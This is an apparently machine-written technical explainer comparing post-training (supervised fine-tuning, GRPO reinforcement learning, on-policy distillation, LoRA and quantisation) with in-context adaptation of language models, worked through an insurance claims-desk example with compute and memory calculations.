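# Post-Training versus In-Context Adaptation of Large Language Models for Specialised Decision-Making

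## Weights, context and the decision task

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each fragment that could come next. Developers train such models on very large collections of text, which makes them generalists. But many organisations want a system that repeatedly makes one kind of decision, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or how much stock to order. They can adapt a general model to such a task in two ways. Post-training changes the numbers inside the model, while in-context adaptation changes only the text that the model receives before it answers.

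### What the model computes, and where it can change

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) follows a car-warranty complaint through the steps. A tokenizer splits the complaint into tokens, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, partly through attention, which lets each position use information from the positions before it. The last layer produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how strongly the random draws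 favour the most probable tokens.

The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

P(answer | input; θ) = P(y₁ | input; θ) × P(y₂ | input, y₁; θ) × …

Here y₁ and y₂ are the first two tokens of the answer, and θ stands for the weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that stay the same from one request to the next. Mo and colleagues' model has about 8 billion of them. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers, including instructions, examples, retrieved documents and the history of the task so far. The context and the weights both appear to the right of the bar, so changing either one changes the probabilities.

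A rule is easier to change and audit in the context than in the weights. Suppose an insurer raises its standard excess, the part of a loss that the customer bears, from 250 to 500 euros. If the figure is in the context, this is a one-line edit that takes effect from the next claim, and an auditor can look up which figure applied on any date. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing knowledge in the weights takes retraining or a targeted edit, with a risk of side effects elsewhere, and that auditing it is hard because it is scattered across billions of parameters.

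Ten thousand settled claims of 2,000 tokens each come to 20 million tokens, twenty times what a million-token context window can hold. Zhou and colleagues also note that models use long inputs unevenly, often missing material in the middle, and that the context is lost when a session ends unless it is saved elsewhere. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) note that weight updates persist and take up no room in the context window, but are costly, and that an update that helps with one task can hurt another.

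The model that an organisation such as an insurer rents or downloads has usually been through a good deal of post-training already. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes post-training as the set of techniques that make a pure next-token predictor useful for later tasks. Lambert also shows an outside estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Lambert uses "base model" for the predictor before any post-training. Here, "base model" means the model before the adaptation under discussion, whatever its developer did earlier, because that is the useful baseline for an insurer.

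### The claims desk

An insurer's claims desk is one example of a specialised decision task. Each claim arrives as a file of about 2,000 tokens containing the customer's account, the relevant policy terms and perhaps a repair estimate. The desk makes a short decision to pay the claim, refuse it or pass the file to an investigator. The outcome is known some months later, such as the amount of the repair bill or a customer's successful challenge to a refusal.

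The sizes are realistic, since Mo and colleagues worked with about 2.0 million real motor-warranty claims and capped each one at 2,048 tokens. But their task was narrower than the desk's. Given the complaint and its diagnosed cause, the model generated the repair action that a technician would record, and a human adjuster decided on approval.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests how well general models decide insurance claims without adaptation. A language model wrote its 3,780 synthetic claim files, which cover motor, property and health insurance, from rules that claims experts had helped to extract. Six general models decided correctly whether a claim was payable in 74% to 80% of cases. Four claims experts, working on about a tenth of the material, averaged 97%. Context may explain some of that gap, because the experts had the text of the individual rules and the models did not when they made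 the payout decision.

The benchmark also shows that a model can judge individual rules accurately and still make mistakes in most files. When asked about one rule at a time and given its text, the most accurate model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged 95.5% of the rules correctly, but it got every rule right in only 36.9% of the files. A file has about 23 rules on average. If errors were independent, that accuracy would leave roughly 35% of files free of mistakes, so the accumulation of errors across rules is enough to explain the drop.

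### Decision tasks and policies

A specialised decision task has a few standard parts. At each step the decision-maker receives an observation, chooses an action from an allowed set, and gets a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The horizon is the number of steps. The history h contains all observations, actions and rewards so far, including the latest observation. A policy is the rule that gives each allowed action a probability in light of that history. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, set up their experiments in these terms. For a language model the policy depends on two further things:

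π(action | history, context; weights), or π(a | h, c; θ) for short.

Strictly, the history is part of the model's context. The formula lists it separately because the task produces it, whereas c stands for the part a designer can choose, such as instructions and worked examples. Sources differ on whether the policy includes the context. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the policy with the model's internal parameters alone. Under that definition, rewriting the prompt would leave the policy unchanged even when it changes what the system does. Mirtaheri and colleagues write the policy as a function of both parameters and context, which is more useful for comparing post-training with in-context adaptation.

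A language model produces tokens, which must be converted into actions. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, treats everything the model generates in a single call as one action. *DORA Explorer* (2026) adds a parser that maps the generated text to an executable action and marks anything unreadable or infeasible as invalid. In their in-context setting, Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for a parser by restricting the output to action tokens and taking the most probable one. The claims desk could do the same with three permitted words. If it lets the model reason at length first, it needs a parser, and any adaptation will partly teach the model the output format.

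Claims triage has a horizon of one, because the decision on one file doesn't affect the next. Managing a warehouse of spare parts over 26 weeks is a sequential task. Each week the manager checks the stock and recent sales and places an order, and an order that is too small in week three may leave a shelf empty in week five. The reward for a good action can therefore arrive long after the action, mixed with the effects of other actions taken in between. The policy also affects which situations it faces later, so early mistakes can lead to states that a competent manager would never have reached. Claims work also becomes sequential if the desk can request documents or send an assessor before it settles a claim.

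In both kinds of task, the decision-maker often has only part of the relevant information. The desk, for example, has only a file about an accident. Zhang and colleagues distinguish fully observed problems from partially observed ones, in which past observations carry information about a hidden state. A policy that uses only the latest observation in a partially observed problem ignores that information.

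A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first input to final outcome. At the desk, it consists of a file, a decision and a score. Rollouts on settled files are quick because the desk can replay an old file and immediately check the new decision against the recorded outcome. For a live claim, it has to wait months. Old records also cover only the action the desk took. If it paid a claim without investigation, the records do not show what an investigator would have found, so anyone who wants to reward a different decision on that file has to estimate it.

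### One objective, two routes

The designer wants the highest expected reward. For a task with horizon T this is

J(c, θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T]

where E denotes an average over tasks and over chance, and γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. With a horizon of one only r₁ remains. The choice between training a model and rewriting its prompt is then part of a single problem:

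maximise J(c, θ) over c and θ, subject to cost ≤ B.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) state the problem in almost this form in *GEPA*, for systems that may chain several model calls. They define the budget B as a maximum number of rollouts because each rollout can use money, time or compute. The claims desk may have a different binding limit, perhaps the number of settled files with a trustworthy outcome.

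Fine-tuning searches over the weights θ with the prompts held fixed, while in-context adaptation searches over the context c with θ held fixed. The context can be one text for all cases or a procedure that assembles a different text for each, for instance by retrieving similar old claims. The fixed prompts used in fine-tuning can also include demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues give their fine-tuned model the same kind of demonstrations as the unadapted model, so their comparison isolates the effect of the weights.

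Since each route is the joint problem with one variable held fixed, the best joint solution cannot be worse than the best solution of either, though a real search may stop far short of that optimum. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, call the joint problem intractable for multi-step systems because the space is huge and there are no gradients through the whole system or correct answers for its intermediate steps. They instead alternate between optimising the prompts and the weights. Bo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, observe that the two searches also differ in kind. Weights are continuous, so an optimiser can nudge all of them slightly in a helpful direction, but prompts are discrete and cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps. Whether a fixed budget is better spent on c, on θ or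 on both is thus an empirical question.

### What a token costs

As a rule of thumb, running a model with N active parameters takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, and training it takes about 6N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses both figures. The forward pass takes about 2N because nearly all the work in a model is matrix multiplication, which uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition for each token.

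Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how small changes would affect the error. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives how much computation this takes. Each layer needs two more multiplications the same size as the one in the forward pass. The first gives the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, or activations, which earlier layers need to compute their own gradients. The second gives the gradient with respect to the weights, which the optimiser uses to update them. Across the model, each adds 2N operations to the forward pass's 2N, for a total of 6N.

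| Processing one 2,000-token file with an 8-billion-parameter model | FLOPs per token | FLOPs per file |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model (forward pass) | 2N = 16 billion | 32 trillion |
| Activation gradients | 2N = 16 billion | 32 trillion |
| Weight gradients | 2N = 16 billion | 32 trillion |
| Training on the file once | 6N = 48 billion | 96 trillion |

One training pass over a file takes as much compute as reading it three times. Writing a 50-token decision adds under one trillion FLOPs to the compute needed to run the model, but writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning first doubles the total. A single training pass over 10,000 settled files takes 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs but is done only once, whereas placing ten old files in the context as examples adds 320 trillion FLOPs to every decision, unless the server can reuse its earlier work on them. The break-even volume is the number of decisions after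 which the compute saved by running the trained model equals the compute used to train it.

N counts only the active parameters, meaning those a token actually passes through. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, these can be a small part of the total. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) explains that only the weight-gradient term shrinks with the number of trained parameters. Training a small add-on to a frozen model therefore still takes about 4N FLOPs per token. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which scores each rollout against others on the same task, must also generate their rollouts, at 2N FLOPs per token, before they can learn from them.

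The rule also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignored this part because it is typically under 10% of the total. The textbook's formula gives its size relative to everything else as T/(8D), where T is now the number of tokens in the text and D is the width of the model, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With a width of 4,096, common in models of 8 billion parameters, the ratio is 6% for a single claim file and about two-thirds with ten example files in front of it. 2N is close enough for short inputs, but it understates the compute that in-context adaptation needs when the context is long.

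### Familiar claims and new lines

The value of an adaptation depends on how well the model handles cases that were not used for it. If the desk adapted its model on motor claims, a claim for a new rear-end collision is in-distribution, because it is the same kind of case with different details. Mo and colleagues' held-out test claims are also in-distribution, since they come from the same warranty records as the training claims. If the insurer then starts to sell medical cover, the first medical claims are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they differ in kind from the data or tasks used for the adaptation. They raise different questions about causes and exclusions, and the reasons for refusing a motor claim may be wrong for a medical one.

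OOD is relative to the adaptation, not to all of the model's training. The base model was probably trained on a lot of text about health insurance, so a medical claim can be OOD for the desk's adaptation but still fairly ordinary for the base model. The definition covers both post-training and in-context adaptation, because a prompt that an automatic search has tuned on motor claims is as much a product of those claims as fine-tuned weights are.

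Lines of insurance differ enough for this to matter. In *InsClaimBench*, all six models did worst on medical claims, and Kimi-K2.6 scored 87% on motor claims but 70% on medical ones. The best model also varied by line, with Kimi-K2.6 leading on motor, Gemini-3.8-Flash on property and critical illness, and GPT-5.6-Sol on medical. Nobody had adapted these models to one line and tested them on another, so the differences reflect how hard each line is for each model, not the effect of a shift. Still, an insurer that chose a model on motor claims alone would have picked Kimi-K2.6, which came second to last on medical claims.

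Many real changes fall between the two cases. For example, repair prices rise, a hailstorm brings a thousand similar claims in a week, or the legal department rewords an exclusion. Outcomes take months to arrive, so the newest files with a known result are always somewhat out of date, and even a desk that never enters a new line of business sees claims that increasingly differ from the data it adapted on.

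## How supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation change a model

Every kind of post-training repeats one basic step. A program runs the model on a batch of text, computes a single number called the loss, and uses the gradient from the backward pass to move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, with one entry per weight, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation all use this step, but they differ in where the text comes from and how the loss scores it.

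### Learning from recorded answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs pairs of an input x and a good answer y. At the claims desk, x is a settled file and y is the decision that turned out to be right. For one pair the loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. Suppose the right answer is the single token "investigate" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it would be only 0.11. The update raises the output score of the correct token in proportion to one minus its probability, so the first file pushes eight times as hard as the second.

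SFT requires no rollouts, and every token of the answer contributes to the gradient. Later gains take more examples than early gains of the same size. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a run in which 400,000 worked solutions brought Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. The score rose with the logarithm of the number of examples, and the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million.

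The SFT loss measures only how much probability the model assigns to the recorded answer. If the desk wrongly refused a claim and nobody challenged the refusal, SFT trains the model to repeat the mistake.

Sequential tasks add a second weakness. A model that imitates a good warehouse manager's records gets little training for the states its own mistakes can lead to, because those states hardly appear in the records. Suppose the model has a 2% chance each week of departing from the manager's policy and, as a worst case, never recovers. On average, it then spends about 6 of 26 weeks off course, or about 20 of 52, so doubling the horizon more than triples the time off course. The same thing can happen inside one long answer, where each token is a step and an early mistake puts the model in a context that the example answers never contained.

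A partial remedy is to let the model make its own attempts and imitate only the ones that succeed. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) does this as one part of a larger method, multiplying the log-likelihood by 1 if an attempt earned a reward and by 0 if it did not. The training text then comes from situations the model reaches itself. But a weight of zero discards the failures, which also carry information.

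### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the failures too. The model produces a rollout y for an input x, and a checker returns a reward R(y). The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of π(y | x; θ) × R(y). Nobody can compute that sum, because there are too many answers. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the gradient of the sum into an average that sampling can estimate:

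∇J(θ) = E[(R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x; θ)]

This is the policy gradient. The baseline b is any number that does not depend on the answer being scored. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one, and a good choice of b makes the estimate less noisy. SFT uses the same ∇ log π term, but the answers come from another source and each has a weight of one. In RL the model generates the answers itself, and the weight can be negative, which makes bad answers less likely.

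Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline by comparing rollouts on the same input. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers each question G times, and each answer receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, the desk might send a motor claim to an investigator, who finds that the accident was staged. Training samples eight rollouts from the model on this file and gives a reward of 1 for "investigate" and 0 for anything else. Two of the eight rollouts receive a reward of 1, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

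| Decision | Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Pay | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the two successful rollouts more likely and the other six less likely, and each success counts three times as much as each failure. The single refusal gets the same penalty as a payment because the reward does not distinguish them, although the refusal may have been the less costly error.

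If all eight rollouts choose "pay", every reward is 0. Subtracting the mean, also 0, leaves 0 for each rollout, so the group produces no update. The same happens if all eight are right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a more general result for rewards of 0 and 1. With k correct answers out of G, the update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average ∇ log π of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 in the example and 0 when the answers are all right or all wrong.

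Unanimous groups are common. If the model decides a file correctly with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.95. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems for which Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts was available. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. With groups of 64, 17% still would, partly because the model solved 11% of the problems in all 64 attempts or in none. A variant called DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. In a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, it improved performance on the hardest problems fastest but required 3.5 times as much sampling.

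### Why one score goes a short way

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout is. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the reward carries 0.29 bits on average. The online RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action. GRPO with a final score therefore gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about the staged accident, notices the suspicious repair bill and then approves the claim anyway. The update makes both the sound observation and the bad conclusion less likely. Training reinforces the observation only over many rollouts, because it appears more often in the ones that succeed.

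Shi and colleagues show how slow this can be. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, without telling it the rules and with a reward only at the end. GRPO with ten rollouts per task reached an average reward of 0.06. They also tried a second method, with similar compute per task, in which the model read feedback on its first attempt, wrote down what to change and tried again, and was then trained on the results. This method reached 0.87. The gains were much smaller on HotpotQA, a question-answering task that gives partial credit. This is consistent with the sparse reward being the obstacle in Sokoban, although the second method also had richer feedback.

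Training therefore normally takes thousands of rollouts. A standard run in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes 200 updates, each using 64 questions with eight rollouts per question, for a total of 102,400 rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. Sampling many rollouts per question matters most when the question is hard. In a simplified model with one parameter per problem, Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the update that unlimited rollouts would give takes 11 rollouts when the success rate is 50% and 69 when it is 5%.

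RL trains the model on the states that its own policy reaches. A warehouse model that orders too little runs out of stock during training, and the final reward reflects how well it handles the shortage. However, RL cannot reinforce an action that the model never samples.

### What a GRPO token costs

Liu and colleagues count 10N FLOPs per generated token for a model with N parameters: 2N for the forward pass that samples the token, 2N for a second forward pass that recomputes its probability, and the usual 6N for the update. The second pass is used because many systems sample with one program and train with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities. GRPO limits how far an update moves each token's probability from its value under the policy that generated the rollout, so the training program computes that value itself. Thinking Machines Lab's implementation reuses the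 probabilities recorded during sampling, which would reduce the count to 8N.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, 102,400 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each require about 16 exaFLOPs (16 × 10¹⁸ operations). This is about 17 times the compute of one SFT pass over the desk's 10,000 settled files.

The 10N rule leaves out the prompt, which is reasonable for mathematics, where questions are short, but not for the claims desk, where the file is 2,000 tokens long. Under the rule, a 50-token decision takes 500N. If the training program also processes the file with every rollout, the second forward pass and the update add 16,000N, which is 32 times the compute counted for the decision. Software that shares this work across a group of rollouts can reduce the total.

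Several common designs cost more than 10N:

- The original GRPO includes a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model. Running that model adds 2N, for a total of 12N. Liu and colleagues switched the penalty off.
- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second model to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this value model is typically about as large as the policy. One forward pass and one update of it would add roughly 8N.
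- Where no program can check an answer, a language model often has to grade it, and the grader's compute comes on top. Lambert lists such graders among the reasons why RL at the largest laboratories uses more compute than small runs suggest.

Lambert also reports that in one day of a Microsoft AI production run, the median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. A claims decision is closer in length to instruction following, unless the model can request documents and wait for replies.

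### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them with the SFT loss. Researchers call this off-policy distillation because the text comes from a policy other than the student's. The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher wrote. Either way, the training text covers only the situations the teacher gets into, so the student can still make mistakes it hasn't seen in training.

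On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the rollout, and the teacher reads it in a single forward pass and returns the probability it would have given to each token. A common loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

KL = E[log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

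The average is over tokens the student generated. If the student writes "refuse" with probability 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the difference of logarithms is 1.79, a large penalty. If the student gives a word 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the difference is −0.47, which acts as a reward. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities match everywhere.

A rollout of 2,000 tokens now yields 2,000 grades, which show roughly where it went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning but barely penalised the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier text. The method also works on unfinished rollouts and needs no reward.

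### Distillation against GRPO at equal compute

On-policy distillation gets more information from each rollout than GRPO does, but it may not use less compute overall, because the teacher has to read every token. Each token takes 10N FLOPs for the student plus 2N for the teacher, where N is the parameter count of the model in question. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, that is almost five times the compute GRPO uses per token.

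Liu and colleagues, a team led from Salesforce AI Research, published the first systematic comparison at matched FLOPs in November 2026. Their students were mostly Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the external teachers were post-trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion. They trained on competition mathematics and programming problems with rewards of 0 and 1, and tested on problems held out from training. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Some results for the 4-billion-parameter student:

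| Task and method | Score | Compute (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GRPO | 33.9% | 10.1 |
| Mathematics, distillation from an external 8B model | 34.2% (its peak) | 27.2 |
| Mathematics, distillation from the student's own GRPO checkpoint | 33.9% | 1.6, plus the teacher's training |
| Programming, GRPO | 46.4% | 0.6 |
| Programming, distillation from an external 8B model | 36.7% (its peak) | 45.7 |
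| Programming, distillation from an external 32B model | 28.7% (its peak) | 68.7 |

GRPO outperformed distillation from an external teacher when both used the same settings. This held when the learning rate, batch size, model sizes, training software and other settings were changed. It also held on new problems of the kind that should have favoured distillation most, where the 1.7-billion-parameter student had failed all 32 trial attempts and a 4-billion-parameter teacher succeeded more than 60% of the time. The number of attempts during training may explain this. Each subset had 442 training problems, so a run of 102,400 rollouts made about 230 attempts at each one. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail all 32 trial attempts, but it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 230.

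Distillation from external teachers did sometimes beat GRPO. Distillation from the external 8B model reached 47.7% on mathematics and outperformed GRPO at equal compute when it used one rollout per question instead of eight and made eight times as many updates. This advantage disappeared on programming and on mixtures of tasks. Distillation also sometimes transferred better to other material. Students distilled only on programming problems scored 7 to 13 points higher on mathematics than students trained on the same problems with GRPO.

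Students of external teachers failed by writing longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit. After training on mathematics, 98% of one student's answers ended at or near the limit and 64% contained repeating loops, compared with 19% and 17% under GRPO. Liu and colleagues think the teacher's token probabilities were too far from the student's own. A desk that restricts the output to one of three words would largely avoid runaway length, so these results apply most directly to models that reason at length before deciding.

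The result was different when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO. With one rollout per question, the student matched this teacher on mathematics using only 0.2 exaFLOPs, a fiftieth of the compute GRPO had needed. But the GRPO run had to come first and had already produced the wanted model, so for a single task, distillation only adds to the compute used.

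Distillation is useful when several specialists have to become one model. Liu and colleagues trained one GRPO specialist for mathematics and one for programming, using 10.7 exaFLOPs in total, and distilled both into a fresh student with another 0.55. The whole procedure matched the accuracy of a single GRPO run on the mixed data while using 42% less compute. With four subjects, it used 32% less. Lambert describes training specialists and merging them by distillation as the characteristic recipe of 2026, with MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek V4 among the examples. An insurer with separate motor, property and medical models could in principle combine them the same way.

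### What the earlier cost claims measured

Thinking Machines Lab's figures from October 2025 look far more favourable to distillation, mostly because they make a different comparison. The company claimed 50 to 100 times less compute for distilling an RL-trained model into the model from which its RL training began, excluding the RL that produced the teacher. Liu and colleagues found their factor of 50 in the same setup, so the two results agree.

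A second claim, of savings between 9 and 30 times, compares on-policy distillation with further SFT. Distillation raised the score of the model that had reached 60% on AIME 2024 to 70% in about 150 updates. Reaching 70% with SFT was estimated to take 2 million examples, but nobody ran that training. The saving is 9 times if the teacher's worked solutions already exist and about 30 times if someone has to generate them. Both figures provide little evidence about how distillation compares with GRPO.

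Liu and colleagues' results do conflict with one from the Qwen team, which Thinking Machines Lab cites. In the Qwen team's comparison, on-policy distillation scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL scored 67.6% after 17,920. GPU-hours depend on the software and hardware as well as the algorithm, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The starting model might explain it, since the Qwen team began with one already trained on a teacher's answers. But Liu and colleagues also started from such a model, a 4-billion-parameter student that scored 51% on mathematics after SFT. GRPO raised its score to 58%, while distillation from either of two 32-billion-parameter teachers lowered it to about 36%. In a further test with Thinking Machines Lab's own training library, distillation ended at 1% on AIME 2024, while GRPO reached 54%.

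Nobody has yet explained why the Qwen team's recipe worked so well. Liu and colleagues tested only the plain reverse-KL loss, and variants that mix in a reward may do better. On present evidence, a team with a working reward has no good reason to expect an external teacher to reduce the compute it needs, and would have to run a small trial to find out whether one does.

### What the claims desk would have to supply

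For supervised fine-tuning, the desk needs files labelled with the right decision. It has ten thousand settled claims, but far fewer may be labelled correctly, because wrong decisions may have gone unchallenged.

RL needs a reward for any decision the model might sample, including decisions the desk never took. It also needs a model that already gets some decisions right, which is likely here, since the unadapted models in *InsClaimBench* decided most claims correctly. Choosing the reward values is harder. If a needless investigation costs 300 euros and a wrongly paid claim costs 8,000, a reward of 0 or 1 trains the model to treat them as equally bad. Mistakes in the reward also matter more than mistakes in a few labels, because RL trains the model towards whatever scores well.

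On-policy distillation can use unlabelled files, but it needs a teacher that decides claims better than the student and whose token probabilities the desk can read. Such a teacher may be hard to find, since the general models in the same benchmark fell well short of the human experts. A teacher that is wrong on a fifth of the files passes many of its errors on to the student, because the loss does not include the outcomes of the claims.

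The teacher can be weaker than the student. SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, reported in July 2026 that RL on a small model can be used to improve a larger model that already outperforms it. The method compares the small model's token probabilities before and after RL, then trains the large model on the difference, using the large model's own rollouts. The desk could then do its expensive exploration on a small model, but it would still need a reward to train that model.

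## Low-rank adapters, quantised models and small models

The training methods described so far update every weight in a model, which takes about eight times as much memory as the weights themselves. An organisation can reduce this memory use by training a small set of added weights, storing the original weights with fewer bits, starting from a smaller model, or doing all three. Each measure can reduce accuracy, and the amount depends heavily on the training settings.

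### A low-rank correction

Most of a model's weights belong to large matrices, and full fine-tuning can change every entry in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Full fine-tuning trains all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million weights in W. LoRA at rank 16 trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

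A reduces the 4,096 numbers that enter the layer to 16, and B expands them back to 4,096. The correction therefore depends on only 16 independent features of the input. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, a developer can keep the correction as a separate adapter or add it permanently to W, which leaves a model of the original size and speed.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) points out that one server can hold a single base model with many adapters and process requests for different adapters in the same batch. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) report 43.6 million trained weights for a rank-16 adapter on Qwen3-8B. At 16 bits per weight, such an adapter takes up about 87 MB, so the claims desk could keep separate adapters for motor, property and medical claims beside one 16 GB base model.

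LoRA reduces compute by less than it reduces the number of trainable parameters, because it only removes the gradient calculation for W. For a matrix of width d, full fine-tuning takes 3d² multiply-and-add steps per token. Thinking Machines Lab calculates 2d² + 6dr for LoRA, where the 6dr steps run and train A and B. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA takes 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, in line with the fall from about 6N to 4N FLOPs per token for the whole model. The proportional saving is smaller in GRPO, from 10N to 8N, because the model still has to generate the rollouts and recompute their probabilities.

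### Storing weights in four bits

Developers normally store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation uses fewer bits by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. Four bits allow 16 values. If the weights in a block run from −0.30 to 0.30, 16 evenly spaced values lie 0.04 apart, and a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.14. The program stores a 4-bit code for each weight and a scaling factor for each block. The NF4 format spaces the values to suit normally distributed weights, while NVFP4, a newer format from NVIDIA, uses one scaling factor for every 16 weights.

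Training 4-bit weights directly is difficult because a typical update is much smaller than the gap between permitted values, so rounding would erase it. QLoRA avoids this problem by freezing a 4-bit base model and training a LoRA adapter in higher precision. It converts the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers before each multiplication, so it saves memory but not FLOPs.

The table below gives the memory needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model under common settings. The settings are 16-bit gradients, a 32-bit copy of every trained weight, and the Adam optimiser, which keeps two 32-bit running averages for each trained weight.

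| Memory (GB) | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used to run the model | 16 | 16.1 | about 6.1 |
| 32-bit copy of trained weights | 32 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradients | 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adam's running averages | 64 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 128 | 16.7 | about 6.7 |

Eight billion weights at exactly 4 bits would take 4 GB. The table gives about 6 GB because the scaling factors need space and some parts of the model usually stay at 16 bits. *QeRL* (2025), a study of RL on quantised models, reports a similar reduction for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 15.2 GB to 5.7 GB. The totals leave out activations, which grow with the length of the text and the number of examples in a batch. Even without them, full fine-tuning does not fit on one 80 GB GPU, while LoRA fits with plenty of room.

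### Training and deploying quantised models

RL has to generate a great many tokens, and converting NF4 weights for each one is slow. The *QeRL* team measured QLoRA training at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of 16-bit LoRA. With NVFP4 and faster software, training ran at 1.2 to 1.5 times that speed, and the team could train a 32-billion-parameter model on a single 80 GB GPU. Its accuracy results for GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were:

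| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None, 16-bit weights | 61.2% | 76.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| LoRA, 16-bit base | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| LoRA, NF4 base (QLoRA) | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| LoRA, NVFP4 base | 83.3% | 88.5% |
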